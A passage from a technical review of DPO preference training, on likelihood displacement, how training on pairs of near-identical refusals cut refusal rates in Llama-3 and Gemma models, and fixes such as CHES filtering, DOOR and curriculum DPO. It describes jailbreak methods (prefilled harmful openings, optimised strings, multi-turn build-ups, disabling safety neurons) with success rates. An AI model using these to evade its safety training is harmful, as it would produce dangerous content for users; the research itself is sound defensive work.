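With an inner product of 0.5, the preferred response becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, as intended. With 1.5, both become less likely if the dispreferred response has the larger gradient, and both become more likely if the preferred one does. In that last case, training makes the model more likely to write a harmful dispreferred response, even though the margin has widened.

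In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, DPO tended to lower the probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses. Yuan and colleagues often found that the gradient was larger for the dispreferred response, which fits the second row.

The inner product grows as the two responses share more wording. To show this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred one became more likely. When both responses continued with the same words, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", the preferred one became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer.

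They explain this token by token. At the token where the responses differ, training widens the gap between the two options' probabilities, as intended. At each later position, it raises the probability of the same token after the preferred beginning and lowers it after the dispreferred one. They assume that the model gives this shared token a lower probability after the dispreferred beginning. A lower probability produces a larger gradient, so the downward push is stronger, and it carries over to the preferred response because the two contexts are so similar.

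In the tests with shared endings, the preferred response became less likely even though the inner product had not exceeded the formula's threshold. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation is too loose there. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining which pairs are risky than for predicting what will happen to a particular pair.

### Why preferring "No" can produce "Yes"

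Razin and colleagues tested displacement in an even simpler setting, with one prompt per run and one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement. They first fine-tuned each model on suitable answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO to train it to prefer one token over another, such as "No" over "Never". They repeated this with ten prompts and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose, to rule out unstable training.

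The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Fall in preferred token | Notable gains, similar meaning | Notable gains, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |
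| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The worst shifts in meaning occurred when the preferred and dispreferred responses had similar meanings. But training a model to prefer "Yes" over "No" moved probability to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless.

These shifts didn't always last. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen after five steps in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept, by 0.40 on average. By step 25, lower-case "no" had the largest gain, at 0.90. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Sure" itself was well above its starting value by step 25 in all five stable runs. A model trained on one pair can therefore favour the opposite answer temporarily, so the damage depends partly on when training stops.

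The experiment used a single prompt and single-token responses, so displacement doesn't require a large dataset, long responses or a shortage of model capacity, which other researchers had suggested as causes. It also occurred without the initial fine-tuning, but in that case only one of the three models, Gemma-2B, shifted towards answers with a different meaning.

The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding, and has another vector $W_z$, the unembedding, for each token $z$ in its vocabulary. The inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$ is the token's score, and a higher score means a higher probability. For one-token responses, the difference between the two log-probabilities is

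$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=\langle W_{y_w}-W_{y_l},\,h\rangle$$

Training increases this difference partly by moving $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. That also changes the score of every other token $z$, in proportion to $\langle W_z,\,W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$.

Suppose the vectors had a single coordinate for agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves $h$ by an amount proportional to −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, which is towards agreement. The scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" then change in the proportions +0.5, −0.5 and −0.75. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also adjusts the vectors of "No" and "Never", which helps "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Real embeddings have many coordinates, and Razin and colleagues found that $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$ often has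 a large component unrelated to $W_{y_w}$. Moving $h$ along this component can raise the scores of tokens with quite different meanings.

Razin and colleagues prove that a preferred token trained on its own never loses probability if $h$ stays fixed and only the token vectors change, so the loss depends on $h$ moving. Yuan and colleagues reach the same result under narrower assumptions. This also weakens a rival explanation by Ren and Sutherland, that lowering one response's probability mainly raises that of responses that are already likely. They derived this "squeezing effect" with $h$ fixed, but in that case the upward push on the preferred token outweighs the effect.

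### A score for risky pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the successive tokens of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly and that displacement should be worse. The formula resembles the entanglement condition for the preferred response, with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. It takes less computation because it needs only one pass of the model over the data and no training.

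The score simplifies the exact result. In the full formula, each inner product between two hidden embeddings has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that most of these coefficients were positive and set them all to 1. Their theory also covers only the rate of change at one moment and assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, which isn't true of real networks.

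The score still worked well in tests. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset of AI-rated responses, and trained three models on separate groups of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. Without exception, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and in the lowest-scoring group the preferred responses became more likely. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these results, although an earlier paper had linked it to displacement.

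Part of what the score picks up is length. More than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings in Llama-3-8B are positive, so a long dispreferred response adds many positive terms and raises the score. For filtering safety data, Razin and colleagues therefore used a version based on averages:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}_x(y_w,y_l)=\frac{\langle H_w,H_l\rangle}{|y_w|\,|y_l|}-\frac{\|H_w\|^2}{|y_w|^2}$$

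where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If the two responses have the same average embedding, this score is zero. If the averages are unrelated, the first term vanishes and the score is clearly negative.

### The refusal experiment

For the safety test, Razin and colleagues took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and put 85% in the training set. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the smaller Gemma-2B-IT, both of which already had some safety training. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two.

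Because the models already refused most of the prompts, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After one pass through the data with DPO, both models refused much less often.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and those on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The models weren't trained to be more helpful, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the fall.

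When both responses in a preference pair are refusals, DPO has no harmful response to make less likely. It raises the likelihood of one refusal relative to the other, but both can still become less likely. The probability then goes to responses outside the pair, some of which comply with the request. Here the reward margin improved even though the preferred responses became less likely and the models produced more harmful output.

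The choice between two similar refusals also carried little information. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they picked the preferred response at random instead of using the reward model.

They tried three remedies:

- Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them.
- Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the preferred response, prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
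- Training on human-labelled responses from many different models, with one refusal and one non-refusal per prompt, caused no displacement and no loss of refusals.

Most of the low-scoring pairs contained one refusal and one non-refusal. When Razin and colleagues trained the models only on pairs of two refusals, refusal rates fell as they had with the full dataset. The same happened with pairs of two non-refusals, which is less surprising because the preferred response in those pairs is unsafe.

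The comparison between remedies isn't quite fair. The training set had about 370 pairs, so 5% is 18 or 19 pairs, fewer than the 32 in one training batch. A single epoch on the filtered pairs would amount to one update of the model, compared with about twelve for the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Similarity between responses could explain this, but so could the number of updates. An equally small random sample would help to separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one. Training on the human-labelled data also used a fifth of the learning rate used for the original pairs, which made it gentler.

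The learning rate also matters for the main result. Razin and colleagues tried five rates and chose the largest at which the loss ended lower than it began. For the original pairs, this was 50 times the rate in their one-token experiments. A developer who used a lower rate might see a smaller effect.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment shows that DPO can undo safety training under particular conditions. Both models were small and already refused most of the prompts, and the training pairs came from their own responses. Razin and colleagues don't claim that the effect is universal, and note that developers have successfully used direct methods to improve general instruction following.

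*SafeDPO* found that DPO on harmlessness labels made a model safer, but under different conditions. The model started out giving mostly unsafe responses, its training pairs often held two harmful responses instead of two refusals, and the test prompts were different. The contrast suggests that near-identical refusals are mainly a problem when developers want to make a fairly safe model safer, as they do when they repeat preference training over several rounds.

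### Adding an SFT term

An SFT term counters displacement by rewarding the preferred response directly. Yuan and colleagues extended their formula to losses with different weights, $d_w$ and $d_l$, on the two responses:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\approx \eta\big(d_w\|g_w\|^2-d_l\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\approx \eta\big(d_w\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-d_l\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

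Here $\eta$ is the step size. In DPO the weights $d_w$ and $d_l$ are equal. An SFT term increases $d_w$ but not $d_l$, so the preferred response is more likely to gain probability. In experiments on Reddit summaries, the methods with an SFT term did raise the preferred response's probability.

But a larger $d_w$ also raises the probability of the dispreferred response. In one example, the squared norms are 1 and 4 and the inner product is 1.5.

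| Ratio of $d_w$ to $d_l$ | Change, preferred | Change, dispreferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

The SFT term works as intended at a ratio of 2, but at 3 it also makes the dispreferred response more likely. With $\beta=0.1$ and a pair at its starting weight of 0.5, an SFT coefficient of 0.05 gives a ratio of 2 and a coefficient of 0.1 gives 3. The ratio also rises during training, because the pair's weight shrinks as the margin grows while the SFT term's weight stays constant. When both responses are refusals, making both more likely is harmless, which may be one reason the SFT term helped in the SORRY-Bench experiment. When the dispreferred response is dangerous, too large a coefficient could make the model more likely to produce it.

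DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a correction only when it is needed. Yuan and colleagues describe it as ordinary DPO as long as the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Once its probability falls below that level, a penalty applies:

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\lambda\max\left(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

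In the earlier case, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 5 and the dispreferred response's by 25, so ordinary DPO has a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127. With $\lambda=0.5$, DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty of 2.5. This lowers the margin to −0.5 and raises the loss to 0.97, so training pushes strongly to restore the preferred response's probability. If the two log-probabilities rise by 25 and 5 instead, the penalty is zero and the loss is still 0.127. DPO-Positive therefore discourages lowering the preferred response's probability but doesn't prevent a harmful dispreferred response from becoming more likely.

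### Changing the gradient instead

Yuan and colleagues outline two designs that deal with both directions. The first, Normalized Preference Optimization, divides each gradient by its own norm before subtracting, so that the step follows

$$\frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|}-\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}$$

If the preferred and dispreferred gradients have squared norms of 1 and 4 and an inner product of 1.5, the preferred response changes by 1 − 1.5/2 = +0.25 and the dispreferred one by 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. If the norms are swapped, the changes are +0.5 and −0.25. To first order, the preferred response becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely unless their gradients point in exactly the same direction. But the method needs the two gradients separately for each pair, whereas ordinary training computes only their combination.

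The second design, Sparse Preference Optimization, uses a learned mask to compare only the tokens that matter in each response. A penalty on the number of tokens selected keeps the mask small. In the tweet example, the mask would ideally keep "Positive" and "Negative" and drop the shared words that cause the problem.

Both designs control only the probabilities of the two responses in the pair. If both responses are refusals, normalising would make one more likely and the other less likely. Whether the model then complies more often still depends on how the probabilities of all other responses change.

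### When the reference model has the wrong order

Displacement concerns a preferred response that loses probability. A separate fault is that DPO can leave the dispreferred response more likely than the preferred one, because the loss rewards improvement over the reference model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, analyse this fault through the gap between the two log-probabilities,

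$$\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

Suppose $\delta$ is −30 under the reference model and −10 after training. The improvement of 20 gives a loss of 0.127 at $\beta=0.1$, but the dispreferred response is still about 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one. Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for the set of models that improve on the reference but still have $\delta$ below zero. They argue that training can stall there because a pair's weight shrinks as $\delta$ rises. In this example, the weight would be below 0.05 by the time $\delta$ reached zero.

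Reinforcement learning has the same limitation. The best model under its objective has

$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

which is also negative if the reference model favours the dispreferred response strongly enough. Yang and colleagues accept this as the correct trade-off between reward and staying close to the reference model. Their main theorem says that DPO and reinforcement learning optimise the same objective only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair in the data.

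That goes too far. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data contain many independent judgements of each pair, the DPO loss is lowest exactly at $\delta_{\pi^*}$, whatever its sign. Yang and colleagues compare $\delta_{\pi^*}$ with a DPO solution in which the gap grows without limit, but this happens when every pair has a single, fixed label, whether or not $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive. They concede in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO works for either sign. The practical observation still holds, since a low DPO loss doesn't mean that the model ranks the two responses correctly.

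They found that 45.5% of the pairs in a version of UltraFeedback broke their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The figure probably overstates how often the model favors worse content. A long response is nearly always less likely than a short one, because its probability is the product of more token probabilities. A preferred response can therefore break the condition because it is longer than the dispreferred one, even if the model doesn't favor the worse content.

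Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds a reward for a larger $\delta$ to the reinforcement learning objective, with strength $\gamma$. After an approximation, this leads to the DPO loss with an offset:

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\big(\delta_{\pi_\theta}-\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big)-\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

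Unlike the fixed offset in SafeDPO, this offset depends on how unlikely the responses are. As written, it would be enormous, since a response with a log-probability of −100 contributes about $10^{43}$. Every pair's weight would then stay at 1, so the experiments, which used $\gamma=0.25$, probably used rescaled probabilities.

In ordinary use, the new method did modestly better than DPO trained on the same data. With a correction for length, it won 26.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, while DPO won 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, it won 32.6% and DPO won 28.9%. The difference was much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately spoiled the reference model by fine-tuning it on dispreferred responses.

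| Share of data used to spoil the reference model | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | Constrained Preference Optimization, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These benchmarks test general helpfulness, not whether the method makes a model refuse more reliably. The method may also fail to prevent displacement, because the offset changes only the weight of each pair and the step still goes in the direction $g_w-g_l$. If that direction lowers the probability of both responses, a larger weight lowers them further.

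### Other explanations from 2025 and 2026

Some later papers look for the cause of displacement outside the individual pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared updates on isolated pairs with updates on many pairs together. Training on one pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one. With many pairs, the gradients from one pair affected related responses in others, which the paper suggests may cause displacement. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' theory that other examples can make displacement worse, most obviously when the preferred response to one prompt is the dispreferred response to another. Refusals to different prompts often use nearly the same words, so a safety dataset could easily contain such conflicts.

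*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) focuses on DPO's dependence on the SFT model it starts from, and proposes a bilevel method, which nests one optimisation problem inside another. The starting SFT model can't fully explain displacement, because Razin and colleagues also saw it without SFT.

A third explanation concerns $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses that cancels out of the DPO loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the implicit reward not being normalised as a result, and adds a regularisation term to correct this. According to its analysis, displacement is concentrated on a few outlier tokens, and the correction acts mainly on low-probability tokens.

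*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Such a penalty can be a function $f(t)$ of the ratio $t$ between a response's new and old probabilities. The paper proves that, to resist displacement, $f$ must have its lowest point at a ratio of 1 or more. The usual function for the KL divergence, $t\log t$, has its lowest point at about 0.37, which is too low to meet this condition. The paper's loss, SquaredDPO, reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a function that meets it may still allow displacement. The proof also covers only ideal solutions, not how training reaches them.

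Researchers also disagree about whether to remove near-identical pairs, as Razin and colleagues did. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) accepts that such pairs are unsuitable for a margin loss but uses them as comparison signals about the underlying goal, since they may still carry useful local information. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its MixDPO method trains on the data in a planned order, and on UltraFeedback with LLaMA-3-8B it outperformed both DPO-Positive and DPO with an added SFT term. For general helpfulness, where either response may be acceptable, a near-tie can still contain information about what people like. In a safety dataset, a near-tie between two refusals is much less informative, and the SORRY-Bench results suggest that training on such pairs can make a model less safe.

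## Why refusals may not hold on unfamiliar prompts

A model that refuses a plainly worded dangerous request may still comply when someone rewords it, spreads it over a long conversation or supplies the opening words of a harmful answer. Researchers call these jailbreak attacks and report the attack success rate, the share of malicious prompts that yield unsafe output. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO leaves models open to such attacks and trace this to two features of its loss.

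### An update that fades too early

One reason refusals may not hold is that the weight on each pair's update shrinks during training. At $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.119 when the gap between the refusal's change in log-probability and the harmful answer's is 20, and to 0.0067 when the gap is 50. The whole gap can come from the harmful answer becoming less likely, so training on a pair may almost stop while the model still rarely refuses.

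The loss also leaves out answers outside the pair. Parameter changes that make a refusal more likely relative to one harmful answer may also make another harmful answer more likely, and nothing in the loss corrects this. Zhao and colleagues consider this especially risky for safety, because there is little training data, most of it in English, while attackers can write any prompt.

A small example shows both effects. Suppose a model without safety training chooses between a refusal, the harmful answer in the training pair, and everything else. Suppose also that training can change each option's score independently. DPO with $\beta=0.5$ raises the refusal's score by 5 and lowers the harmful answer's by 5. The last two rows show how strongly DPO and SFT would push each score at that point.

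| | Refusal | Harmful answer in the pair | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Probability after DPO | 12.9% | 0.0006% | 87.1% |
| Next push from DPO | +0.003 | −0.003 | 0 |
| Next push from SFT on the refusal | +0.87 | almost 0 | −0.87 |

DPO now makes only small updates on this pair, although the model refuses only 13% of the time. SFT would keep raising the refusal's probability, because its updates shrink toward zero only as that probability approaches 1. SFT also pushes the other answers down in proportion to how likely they are.

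The result depends heavily on $\beta$. At the common setting of 0.1, DPO's weight would still be 0.27 at this point, and training would continue until the refusal was almost certain. Zhao and colleagues used 0.5, so their DPO models reached any given weight at a gap one-fifth as large. Like their analysis, the example also treats each answer as a single choice with its own score, whereas real answers are long and share parameters.

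Their measurements support part of the argument. They gave trained models the start of a harmful answer and measured how likely each was to switch to a refusal. The refusal's tokens were less likely under the DPO model than under the original model.

### Separate losses for refusals and harmful answers

Rafailov and colleagues regarded the shrinking weight as a safeguard against degenerate models. The two views are compatible, because the shrinking weight helps when training is meant to make a harmful answer less likely but is a drawback when training is meant to make a refusal more likely. Zhao and colleagues propose Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), which uses a separate loss for each task.

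The first part is SFT on refusals. In addition to the prompt $x$, the model sees the first few tokens of a harmful answer $y_l$, placed as if it had written them itself, and must continue with the refusal $y_w$:

$$L_{\mathrm{refuse}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,\;y_{l,<k})$$

The cut-off $k$ is random, so training teaches the model to stop after openings of different lengths. Ordinary refusal data lack such examples because a refusal normally starts at the first word.

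The second part is Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Apart from the factor $2/\beta$, this is the DPO loss without the preferred response. The simplest alternative is gradient ascent, which increases the SFT loss on harmful answers. A log-probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent never converges and keeps changing parameters that the model also uses for ordinary text. In the experiments, it substantially lowered scores on general tests and left a model writing gibberish.

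NPO starts with the same push but reduces it as the harmful answer becomes less likely. If $\rho$ is the answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, the push has the strength

$$w=\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1+\rho^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $\rho=1$ and $w=1$. With $\beta=0.5$, the strength $w$ falls to 0.54 after the log-probability drops by 2, to 0.15 after a drop of 5, and to 0.013 after a drop of 10. Under gradient ascent, it would stay at 1.

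DOOR adds the two parts together:

$$L_{\mathrm{DOOR}}=L_{\mathrm{refuse}}+L_{\mathrm{NPO}}$$

Without the harmful openings, DOOR starts training by moving in exactly the same direction as DPO. Its SFT term pushes likely answers outside the pair down with strength 1, and its NPO term pushes them up with strength $w$, so the net downward push is $1-w$. This is zero at the start and grows as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The gradient that Zhao and colleagues print omits NPO's factor of 2, which makes the downward push appear to be present from the first step.

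They also trained on ordinary instructions with SFT to protect general ability. In the full loss, the SFT term has a weight of 0.8 and DOOR has a weight of 0.2.

### Giving more weight to the words that refuse

Most words in a long refusal do little to refuse. Polite offers of help and lists of alternatives can fill several paragraphs, and SFT counts each of their tokens as much as "cannot". Weighted DOOR (W-DOOR) multiplies the loss on each refusal token $y_t$ by

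$$\omega_t=\left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where $\pi^*$ stands for an ideally safe model and $\tau$ controls how much the weights vary. In practice, a model already trained with DPO can take the place of $\pi^*$. With $\tau=5$, the value in the main results, a token that the DPO model makes 1,000 times more likely gets a weight of about 4. One that it makes ten times less likely gets 0.63.

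DPO can still be used to set the token weights even if it doesn't make refusals likely enough, because the weights need only indicate which tokens distinguish a refusal from other text. Zhao and colleagues found that when a refusal followed a harmful opening, "cannot" and similar turning points had high weights. Without such an opening, most of the high weights fell on tokens of no particular significance. Changing $\tau$ or the form of the weight made little difference to robustness.

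### What the tests measured

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT on 400 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, along with 400 ordinary ones. The original models wrote the refusals. A copy that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply wrote the harmful answers, and people checked both.

The tests covered four kinds of attack: harmful openings supplied for the model's response, optimised strings added to a prompt, optimised prompts that still read naturally, and conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. HellaSwag tests common sense. XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. The tables list attack success rates first, and lower rates are better.

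**Llama-3-8B-Instruct**

| Method | Harmful opening | Optimised string | Optimised prompt | Several turns | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 57.7% | 40.9% |
| SFT with harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 56.4% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 56.5% | 40.7% |
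| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 57.3% | 44.0% |
| Representation Rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% | 57.4% | 40.4% |
| Tampering Attack Resistance | 53.6% | 35.9% | 57.8% | 51.1% | 52.2% | 30.2% |

**Gemma-2-2B-IT**

| Method | Harmful opening | Optimised string | Optimised prompt | Several turns | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.6% | 19.0% | 9.8% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 42.2% |
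| SFT with harmful openings | 1.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| DPO | 6.0% | 14.8% | 4.8% | 44.6% | 47.8% | 43.8% |
| DOOR | 0.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% | 52.5% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 10.3% | 2.0% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 44.0% |

DPO did clearly worse than DOOR against harmful openings and optimised strings. But it did slightly better than SFT against optimised strings on both models, so its poor generalisation doesn't extend to every attack. DPO also lowered Gemma's HellaSwag score by nearly six points.

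Multi-turn conversations remained a problem. On Llama, W-DOOR's advantage over DPO amounted to seven of the 94 conversations tested. On Gemma, DOOR did worse than DPO. Representation Rerouting, which redirects a model's internal states when harmful content starts to form, did much better on conversations but poorly on harmful openings. The model used to test it was a published one with different training data, partly in the style of the benchmark behind the two optimised attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

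Zhao and colleagues also optimised the attack strings and prompts against the original models, then reused them on the trained ones. The conversations used in the attacks likewise contained replies from the original models. An attacker who could adapt to the trained model might succeed more often.

The XSTest refusal rates are useful only for comparing models within the same table. The 42% rate for the original Gemma is surprisingly high, and *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) measured 2% for the same model. That paper counts 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, whereas Zhao and colleagues report using 350 safe ones, so their set may include questions that a model should refuse. DOOR hardly changed the original models' refusal rates, while W-DOOR raised them by two to three points.

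### How much comes from the data

The SFT model in the tables was trained on harmful openings with an ordinary loss, so its results show how much the added data helps without NPO. On Llama, this training lowered the success rate of harmful openings from 54.7% to 7.1%. Adding NPO lowered it by another 1.6 points, and the token weights lowered it by a further 2.1. Most of the improvement on this attack therefore came from showing the model refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer. This improvement is also the least surprising, because the attack has the same form as the training examples.

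NPO lowered the attack success rate of optimised strings by five points on both models, but had a smaller effect on optimised prompts. The token weights helped mainly with conversations.

Zhao and colleagues also trained each method with and without the harmful openings. Models trained without them tended to become more vulnerable as the supplied opening grew longer. Adding them made every method more robust but helped DPO less than SFT, so the data can't be the whole explanation. DPO's smaller gain agrees with the claim that it is a poor way to learn a refusal, even from suitable examples. The size of the effect is less certain, since it is unclear from the main results whether the DPO model in the tables was trained with the added data.

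Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained Gemma-2-2B using W-DOOR with the original settings, then tested it on less familiar prompts, using ten kinds of reworded request from SORRY-Bench. The model fulfilled 35.4% of these requests, compared with 41.6% before training. Its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 9%. W-DOOR had nearly eliminated the success of harmful openings on the same model, so robustness to an attack that resembles the training data carried over only weakly to other wordings.

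### Better results from the same loss

Two later methods keep DPO's loss but change how training proceeds, and both improve on ordinary DPO. This suggests that the loss is not the main obstacle.

One is Staged-Competence, a form of curriculum learning from Kumar and colleagues, in which training moves from easy pairs to hard ones. To judge difficulty, they let the untrained model answer each prompt and convert its answer $\hat y$, the safe response and the unsafe response into vectors $e$ that represent their meaning. The difficulty score is

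$$m=\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y_w})-\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y_l})$$

where the cosine measures similarity. A high score means that the model already answers more like the safe response, so the pair is easy. The method sorts all pairs by this score and divides them into three stages. Within a stage, it draws from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and gradually takes in harder ones. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

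Replacing the reference reverses the fading of the update, because it resets all implicit rewards to zero and so gives every pair a weight of 0.5 again. Kumar and colleagues saw the margin jump at the start of each stage and attributed this to the harder pairs, but the restored weights could also explain it.

The models tested were versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without built-in safety guardrails. Each was trained on pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe dispreferred one. The unfamiliar prompts came from three benchmarks that the training data did not include. The table averages the results over the three models.

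| Method | Order of pairs | Reference model | Harmful responses, unfamiliar prompts | Attack success, harmful opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | Fixed | 23.5% | 45.3% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3% | 40.8% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Growing pool | Fixed | 13.9% | 33.2% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, random within each | Replaced | 19.1% | 34.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, growing pool within each | Replaced | 9.9% | 22.6% |

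The growing pool improved results on unfamiliar prompts more than replacing the reference did. Easy pairs stay in the pool longest, so the model sees them more often, and the improvement is therefore not purely an effect of order. For harmful openings, the two changes helped about equally, and combining them worked best.

The gain was largest on malware and cyberattacks, the topic with the least training data. It made up 2.1% of the training prompts, and its rate of harmful responses fell from 24.2% with standard DPO to 3.8%. Over-refusal stayed near zero, and general test scores changed by about three points at most. In a separate comparison on Qwen3 with one training run per size, the advantage over standard DPO grew from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion.

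The margin on held-out pairs grew to about 2.5 times its value under standard DPO, but the share of pairs in which the model assigned the safe response a higher probability hardly changed, rising from 88.9% to 90.0% on LLaMA. A developer who looked only at that share would have missed most of the improvement in safety.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's method, Addition by Subtraction, changes which parts of the model learn to refuse. Earlier research had found that refusals often depend on a small group of neurons, and that disabling them makes a model comply with harmful requests. The method finds neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless versions of similar prompts. It then switches them off a few at a time during DPO training, starting with the most important, so the model has to learn to refuse without them. At the end, it switches them all back on.

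Dashtbani and Dmitrienko compared this with plain DPO on Gemma-2-2B-IT. They measured the average harmfulness of the model's answers, from 0 to 1, after an attacker had searched for safety neurons and disabled them. XSTest refusals show how often the model refuses harmless requests.

| Training | Harmfulness under attack | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 2% |
| DPO, no neurons switched off | 0.52 | 7% |
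| DPO, random neurons switched off | 0.50 | 6% |
| DPO, all safety neurons switched off at once | 0.38 | 3% |
| DPO, safety neurons switched off gradually | 0.23 | 4% |

The benefit extended to attacks that only change the prompt. On the ten kinds of reworded request, Gemma's fulfilment rate fell from 41.6% to 13.2%, a much larger drop than with W-DOOR. The rate fell from 48.3% to 17.8% on Llama-3-8B, from 53.1% to 33.0% on Llama-3.2-3B, and from 68.8% to 27.2% on Qwen-3-4B.

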